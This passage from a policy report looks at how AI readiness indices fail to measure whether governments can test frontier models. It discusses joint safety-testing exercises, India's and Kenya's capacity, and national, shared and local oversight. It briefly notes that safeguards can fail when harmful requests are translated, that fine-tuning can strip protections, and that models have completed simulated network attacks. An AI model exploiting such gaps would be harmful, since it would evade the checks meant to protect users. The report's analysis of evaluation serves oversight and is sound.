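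Membership clearly isn't the only thing that affects scores on this pillar. Norway, Iceland and China all score between 76 and 78, though none was a founding member of the network. Canada was a founding member, and in 2024 it promised its own safety institute C$50 million over five years, but it scores lower than Kenya. The scores could still be accurate, because Resilience also covers the effects of AI on jobs, society and the environment, but a reader cannot use them to tell which of two governments is better able to examine a model.

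The network began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iida and colleagues also list New Zealand as a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes testing more accurately than the old one, which suggested that every member had a safety institute, although Kenya had no dedicated institute when it joined.

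Members have tested models together, which is better evidence of ability than membership alone. Britain, Singapore and the United States ran the first joint exercise in 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1. The second involved more members, including Kenya, and examined whether safeguards worked equally well in ten languages, one of which was Kiswahili. The testers translated harmful requests, sent them to two open-weight models and had people who spoke each language check the answers. A third exercise, in 2025, applied a similar approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision.

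This work is valuable because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may agree to it in Kiswahili, and a tester in London who can't read Kiswahili is unlikely to notice. But anyone could download the two models in the second exercise, and neither was among the most capable of its time. The exercise therefore doesn't show that Kenya could get an unreleased model from its developer, run specialised tests on it or persuade the developer to fix any problems it found.

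To judge whether Kenya can examine frontier models now, an outsider would need to know which public body does the testing, how many people it employs, what its budget is and what it has published under its own name. None of these facts affects Kenya's score for membership.

Some of this information could come from reviews of what members do. For example, *Assuring AI in 2025* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025) examines the activities of the safety institutes and the network's partners, and recommends ways to validate generative AI. An index maker could use a review like this to score a country for the tests it has run.

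### India's institute

India's case is almost the reverse of Kenya's, as it announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025 but was not among the network's founding members. The institute follows a hub-and-spoke plan, in which a small central body coordinates work by universities and other partners. This suits India because many of its best researchers already work in universities and would not have to move to a ministry. But a professor who studies bias in language models has other duties and may not be free when the government wants a new frontier model tested within two weeks.

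Little of India's spending on AI goes to safety. In 2024, the government approved about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) for the IndiaAI Mission over five years. It set aside 20.46 crore of this (about $2.5 million, or 0.2%) for "safe and trusted AI", the part of the programme that includes the institute. Britain's institute had more than 30 times that five-year sum in a single year. Salaries are lower in India, but not by enough to close a gap of that size.

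Computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle. Iida and colleagues report that India has acquired 38,000 AI processors, far more than its original target of 10,000. If the institute could use a small share of them, it could run the largest open-weight models itself. These processors count toward India's score under AI Infrastructure, whether or not anyone uses them to test a model.

India's 2025 governance guidelines also provide for an AI Governance Group, advised by a committee of technology and policy experts. These bodies could be important if the institute finds a serious problem, because somebody has to decide what to do about it. But an expert committee that meets a few times a year can't replace people who test models full-time.

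India ranks about 40th for Resilience, with 59.46, 22 places below Kenya, even though it has an institute and thousands of processors. The pillar probably reflects things other than the ability to examine frontier models, such as documents on AI's social effects. India might still be worse than Kenya at examining models, particularly if its institute has few full-time staff, but neither the Resilience scores nor the existence of an institute is enough to show whether it is.

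### The makers' reply

Oxford Insights and UNESCO can reply that they never set out to measure the ability to examine frontier models. Oxford Insights is interested in public benefit and UNESCO in ethical use, so leaving this ability out does not make their instruments defective.

The reply is a good one for most of the Oxford Insights index. The foreword to the 2025 edition predicts a clearer division between "model makers", the few countries that can build the most advanced AI, and "model takers", which have to manage its effects. Most of the 195 countries in the index are model takers. Their governments have to decide how to teach children about AI, what to buy for hospitals and how to protect people's data. An index that helped with these decisions would be useful even if it didn't cover the ability to examine frontier models.

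Index designers also have a statistical reason to leave out an indicator of the ability to examine frontier models. Perhaps ten or twenty governments could show that they had examined one, so about 175 countries would score zero. The indicator would not distinguish Ghana from Bolivia, and would mostly add points to countries that already rank near the top.

But the reply works less well for the Resilience pillar. Iida and colleagues say that the pillar covers "actively monitoring" new risks to national safety and security, and it is hard to monitor the risks of advanced AI without examining a model or a developer's evidence. A minister who reads that their country ranks 18th for Resilience could reasonably believe that somebody in the government is doing this monitoring. UNESCO has a similar problem because it includes the ability to assess AI systems in its definition of capacity but barely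 asks about it.

The makers could change this without redesigning their indices. Iida and colleagues say they will refine their approach in 2026, and they are already inviting governments to submit evidence. Between July and October 2026, Oxford Insights published articles on frontier AI, bilateral cooperation on AI safety, and the limits of voluntary restraint by developers. Oxford Insights could publish a separate column on countries' ability to examine frontier models and leave it out of the total score. This would inform readers without widening the gap between rich and poor countries in the ranking.

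### What a direct measure would ask

A direct measure would ask what a government has done, because this is harder to fake than an institution or a plan. These questions would cover most of the checklist:

1. Has a public body tested a frontier model in the past 12 months? Which version did it test, and was this before or after release?
2. Did the testers have any access that an ordinary customer lacks, such as a version without safeguards?
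3. Has the government obtained non-public information from a developer, such as test records or incident reports? Did it use a legal power or an agreement?
4. How many people did the work, and how many of them were public employees?
5. How did the government protect the model and the findings?
6. Did the examination reveal anything that the developer had not already reported?
7. Did anyone act on a finding, for example by delaying a purchase, issuing a warning or getting the developer to change the model?

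The twelve-month limit matters because frontier models change quickly. A government that tested a model in 2024 and then lost its team would get no credit two years later. Asking about the version also prevents a government from presenting a test of a small, old model as frontier scrutiny.

The sixth question is the best protection against token efforts. A ministry could truthfully answer yes to the first question after spending an afternoon typing requests into a chatbot, but it would be unlikely to find anything new. A "no" to the sixth question is harder to interpret, since a thorough examination may find that the developer was right. Assessors would have to read that answer alongside a description of the tests.

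Some answers would need to stay confidential. No government should publish a method for defeating a model's safeguards, and a developer may provide records only if they are kept secret. But a government could still disclose that it had tested a model, how many people took part and whether anything changed as a result.

Index makers could also check the answers with the developers. At least 12 companies have published frontier safety frameworks, so an index maker could write to each one and ask which governments had tested its models or received non-public information in the past year. That would take a few dozen messages, compared with a search through the websites of 195 governments. Some companies would refuse to answer, and others might exaggerate their cooperation with governments they wanted to please. But if a government said it had examined an unreleased model and the developer had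 no record of this, the index maker would know to ask for more evidence before awarding points.

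## Whether each developing country needs that ability itself

Most developing countries would probably score close to zero on a direct measure of the ability to scrutinise frontier AI, but that matters only if they need to do the scrutiny themselves. A small country relies on other countries' crash tests for the cars it imports, and its own inspectors check the brakes and tyres of the cars on its roads.

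Some people think this can't work for AI and that governments need their own testers. Others want countries to share the testing, and still others would have scarce technical staff focus on the AI systems that local banks, hospitals and ministries use. Each view implies a different measure of oversight capacity, and a country can score well on one and badly on another.

### The case for national testers

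The best reason for a government to have its own testers is that foreign tests may not cover the way its people use a model. The World Bank warns that a language model may perform poorly in a place that its training data doesn't represent. Small changes in the wording of an instruction, or a new version of the model, can change the answer dramatically. The Bank therefore recommends testing each use with inputs as close as possible to the real ones. Suppose a health ministry in Malawi wants a chatbot to advise pregnant women in Chichewa. A test conducted in English in London can't show whether the chatbot would recognise a dangerous symptom from a village woman's description.

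Dependence on foreign suppliers is another reason. According to *Middle power AI agency*, from the American think tank Brookings, a US export-control directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. ORF Middle East, a branch of the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, calls access to frontier models a sovereignty problem. It wants the countries that consume these models to build their own governance frameworks instead of choosing between American and Chinese AI.

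Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) similarly concludes from past cyberattacks that governments in a crisis need technical authority, trusted information and private channels to other states and companies. It adds that most decision-makers, apart from the few with access to the most powerful models, lack the data, tools or networks to prepare for the next crisis.

The argument about language is stronger than the one about bargaining power. A national testing team could not have kept Anthropic's models available in June, and if it used them through a paid account, it would have lost access along with everyone else. But the team could have found out in advance which open-weight model could take over a ministry's work. That would be valuable, but it only requires testing models on the ministry's own tasks, which is much easier than judging all the risks of a frontier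 model.

Bargaining power also depends on the size of the market. Meta said it might leave Nigeria, a country of more than 200 million people, over a fine. A developer would find it much easier to leave a country of two million, however good that country's testers were.

Some governments may also have signed trade agreements that limit their right to demand the code their testers would need to examine. The World Bank reports that digital trade agreements increasingly protect source code and algorithms from disclosure requirements. It advises negotiators to insist on exceptions for enforcing the law and for government purchases.

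### The case for sharing the work

Developers sell the same models in many countries, so if a hundred governments ran the same test, 99 of them would learn little. This argument is most convincing for tests of dangerous capabilities. ORF Middle East reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. Companies in Accra use much of the same software as companies in London, so Ghana doesn't need to repeat the test, but it does need to receive the result quickly and know which of its own networks are exposed.

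Sharing a testing team also spreads its cost. According to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, published in October 2026, Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and only 5% of the region's data centres are ready for AI. The Bank recommends regional cooperation to share the high fixed costs of digital infrastructure, and the same reasoning applies to testing. If a regional testing team cost $1 million a year, 20 member countries splitting the bill equally would each pay $50,000.

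Supporters of sharing this ability disagree about who should do the sharing. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Wyckoff (2025) argues that AI governance should not be consolidated in one place, because he thinks only a network of many bodies can keep up with the technology. He wants that network to involve more people from low- and middle-income countries, particularly in writing technical standards.

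*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty covering any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and of their developers' information security and internal governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Developing countries would gain far more from this treaty than from a voluntary exchange of reports, but it would need the consent of the countries where the developers are based, above all the United States and China.

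In September 2026, Oxford Insights published an article titled *The case for bilateral AI safety*. Three months earlier, it had published another on what the contest over AI governance means for "middle states". Cooperation between two governments is easier to arrange than a treaty, and it could give a small country access to a larger partner's test results. The firm's index could give a country credit for such an agreement if the country had actually received results under it.

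### What governments have learned from joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has provided most of the evidence on shared testing. In its first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran Llama 3.1 on three standard tests: school mathematics problems, a reading comprehension test and exam questions in fourteen languages. The network acknowledged that some of these tests were probably too easy to reveal much about a modern model. The aim was to learn how to run a test together, so the teams met weekly and recorded their choices.

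Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, says this exercise showed that testing in several languages is feasible and that the teams' methods need to match. If one team lets a model work through a problem step by step and another asks the same model only for the answer, their scores will differ. A small country that relies on other people's results therefore needs somebody who can understand how those results were produced.

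Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which compared ten languages, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The network also wanted to know whether an AI system could grade the answers as well as a person. The other participants were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

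The two models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Korea AISI reports that grading is inherently subjective, translation is imperfect and automated grading has limits. A request that is plainly criminal in English may sound innocent when translated literally. If the model then answers it, the translation error will look like a failure of the model's safeguards.

These difficulties support a mixed arrangement. A central team can write the requests and run the models, but it needs Kiswahili speakers to check the translations and judge the answers. Kenya can supply these speakers without building a full testing institute, and Tanzania, where Kiswahili is also widely spoken, could use the results. But the lessons are mostly about how to test, so a regulator in Nairobi or Dar es Salaam couldn't decide from them whether to approve a particular product.

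In the third exercise, on AI agents, Singapore led one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led another on cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute lists nine participants, of which Kenya is the only developing country. Kenya's participation in two exercises is good evidence that a lower-middle-income country can contribute. But so far mainly rich countries have done this work together, and other developing countries would have to rely on what the participants publish.

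### Regional and global arrangements

In April 2025, 49 African countries and the African Union endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which calls for safeguards to protect dignity, rights and the environment. Smart Africa, an alliance of 42 countries and partners including companies, has set up an Africa AI Council to involve a wider range of people in AI policy. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 17 countries adopted a similar declaration in Cartagena, Colombia, in August 2024. The World Bank considers both declarations largely strategic, not binding.

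The Southeast Asian association ASEAN has made more practical plans. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), ASEAN, the Gulf Cooperation Council and China agreed in May 2025 to develop a joint data security framework and share skills programmes. Shared training could eventually help a country staff a testing team, though the agreement concerns skills in general.

Data protection authorities have gone further than any of these groups. More than 130 of them belong to the Global Privacy Assembly, which set up a working group on cross-border enforcement in 2021. The group's first meeting led to a joint investigation of Clearview AI by the Australian and British authorities. A similar group for AI could let a small regulator join an investigation it couldn't run alone. But even a good investigation doesn't guarantee that the company will obey, as Italy's unenforced fine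 against Clearview shows.

The United Nations has the widest membership. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states. Before that, many governments had been absent from the main discussions. According to a UN analysis of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN system, cited by the World Bank, seven countries, all rich, had joined all seven, while 118 had joined none. Of the 108 countries in the UN's African and Asia-Pacific groups, 92 had joined none.

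These figures matter for shared testing, even though a dialogue doesn't test models, because the participants in shared testing decide what to test. A network of rich countries may test for bioweapons and cyberattacks first and take years to test for fraud in Hausa. Schoemaker (2026), in *The Politics of Inevitability*, argues that competing American, Chinese and UN-led approaches to AI governance are pushing countries with limited capacity to align with a bloc, when they should be shaping their own future. If he is right, a country that only receives test results will also have its priorities set by others. A government could reduce this problem by contributing even one or two people to the joint work, as Kenya has.

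### The case for overseeing local uses

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* puts less weight on frontier models. Developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers to reap [AI's] benefits," Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, said at the launch, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*. The Bank recommends that countries start with existing AI tools, then adapt them to local languages and needs. It particularly favours "small AI", meaning cheap tools for specific tasks, some of which work by text message or on a basic phone.

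If these are the systems a country will depend on, its few technical staff should arguably inspect them first. A small system can do a lot of damage without any of the capabilities that frontier testers look for. In Bangladesh, researchers found that a machine learning model that used mobile phone data to identify poor households had an error rate about 20% higher than a conventional method that estimates poverty from household characteristics. An institute in London would have no reason to test this model, but a statistician in Dhaka could compare its choices with a household survey and advise against using it.

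Such checks have to continue after launch. The World Bank notes that a model's performance can drift as conditions change, and suggests that a social protection agency periodically survey a representative sample of people to check that those receiving benefits are poor and those not receiving them aren't. A government might need to do this work every year for every important system it runs. Peru requires public bodies that use AI to have regular digital-security audits, which look for bias as well as vulnerabilities.

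The Bank is enthusiastic about AI adoption, but it wants safeguards in place before AI spreads widely, because harm can spread faster than benefits and lost trust is hard to recover. It thinks it is too early to recommend a general AI law to every developing country. It advises governments with weak regulators to begin by applying existing laws, finding the gaps in them, and using voluntary international standards to teach organisations how to assess a system's impact.

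But the Bank also says that acting alone isn't viable for most developing countries, and it urges them to cooperate on enforcement and standards. Its report therefore supports combining local oversight with international cooperation, and it doesn't justify ignoring frontier models.

Frontier models will also reach a country whatever its government prefers. According to the World Bank, middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. Even if a government buys only small AI, some of its citizens will still ask a chatbot for medical advice, and criminals abroad can use a frontier model to attack its hospitals.

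Small AI may also contain a frontier model, or one closely related to it. A company might take a general-purpose model, train it further on local crop data (known as fine-tuning) and sell it to an agriculture ministry as a simple farming assistant. The World Bank warns that fine-tuning can undo a model's built-in protections. If that happens, tests of the original model are little guide to how the adapted version behaves. This weakens the case for relying only on shared tests, because each country may have different adapted versions, but it also means that local inspectors need some of the skills of a frontier tester.

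### What each answer would measure

If every government needs its own testers, an index should record how many it employs and how many tests they run. If countries should share testing, the index should record whether a government receives the results and has people who can interpret them. If overseeing local uses of AI comes first, the index should count inspections and record what happened after them.

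A hypothetical country shows how much this choice matters. It has two million people and three technical staff, one each at the central bank, the data protection authority and the medicines regulator. Twenty AI systems there make important decisions about people, and eight frontier models are in wide use. A regional body sends the government test results for six of the eight.

One person needs three months to inspect a local system, or to check one model's shared results against local languages and uses. Testing a frontier model takes two people six months. Suppliers correct 80% of the faults that inspectors find. The three staff currently inspect ten local systems a year and check the shared results for two models.

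Three simple scores, each out of 100, match the three answers:

- **Own tests** is the number of frontier models tested, divided by a target of four a year.
- **Shared results** is the share of the eight models for which results arrive, multiplied by the share of those results that staff check. At present this is 6/8 × 2/6 = 25%.
- **Local oversight** is the share of the 20 local systems that staff inspect, multiplied by the share of faults that suppliers correct. At present this is 10/20 × 80% = 40%.

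The government could also use the same three people differently:

| How the three staff spend the year | Own tests | Shared results | Local oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at present | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Two test frontier models, one inspects local systems | 50 | 0 | 16 |
| One checks shared results, two inspect local systems | 0 | 50 | 32 |
| All three inspect local systems | 0 | 0 | 48 |

A government that cared about its rank would choose whichever row scored better on the index. If the index measured whether a country ran its own tests, the government would move two people to testing frontier models and leave 16 of the 20 local systems uninspected. The frontier models would probably have already been tested better elsewhere, but nobody else would inspect the local systems.

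A plain headcount would not show any of these differences, since the country has three technical staff in every row. Recording only whether test results arrive would be even worse, because the country would score 75 in every row, including the two in which nobody checks the results.

The score also depends on the target. If the target were two frontier tests a year instead of four, the second row's score for own tests would be 100 without any extra work.

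Losing one person would hurt frontier testing most. If one of the two frontier testers resigned in January and the government couldn't replace them, the country's score for running its own tests would fall from 50 to 0, because each test takes two people. If all three staff were inspecting local systems and one resigned, its score for local oversight would fall from 48 to 32.

For most small countries, the option in the third row looks like the best use of three people. Compared with the present arrangement, the country does two fewer local inspections a year but checks the shared results for twice as many models. The person who checks them could also contribute to joint tests in the country's own languages, which would give the country some influence over what the network examines.

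Large countries such as India and Brazil have a stronger case for testing frontier models themselves. Developers want to keep their markets, and India has dozens of major languages that foreign testers are unlikely to cover well. Both countries can also afford frontier testers without taking inspectors away from local systems. Kenya is in between, with experience of joint testing but far less money.

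The costs are uncertain for all of them. The World Bank puts the cost of a regulatory sandbox for financial technology at anywhere from about $25,000 to more than $1 million. Sandboxes involve different work from model testing, but such a wide range suggests that a government should estimate the cost of its own plan before it copies another country's institute.

An index could allow for these differences by giving governments credit for scrutiny of frontier models whether they run their own tests or use shared ones, as long as they can name a result and say what they did in response. It should be less flexible about local inspections, because Britain's institute can test a model on behalf of every country that uses it but has no authority to examine a lender's credit-scoring system in Ghana.
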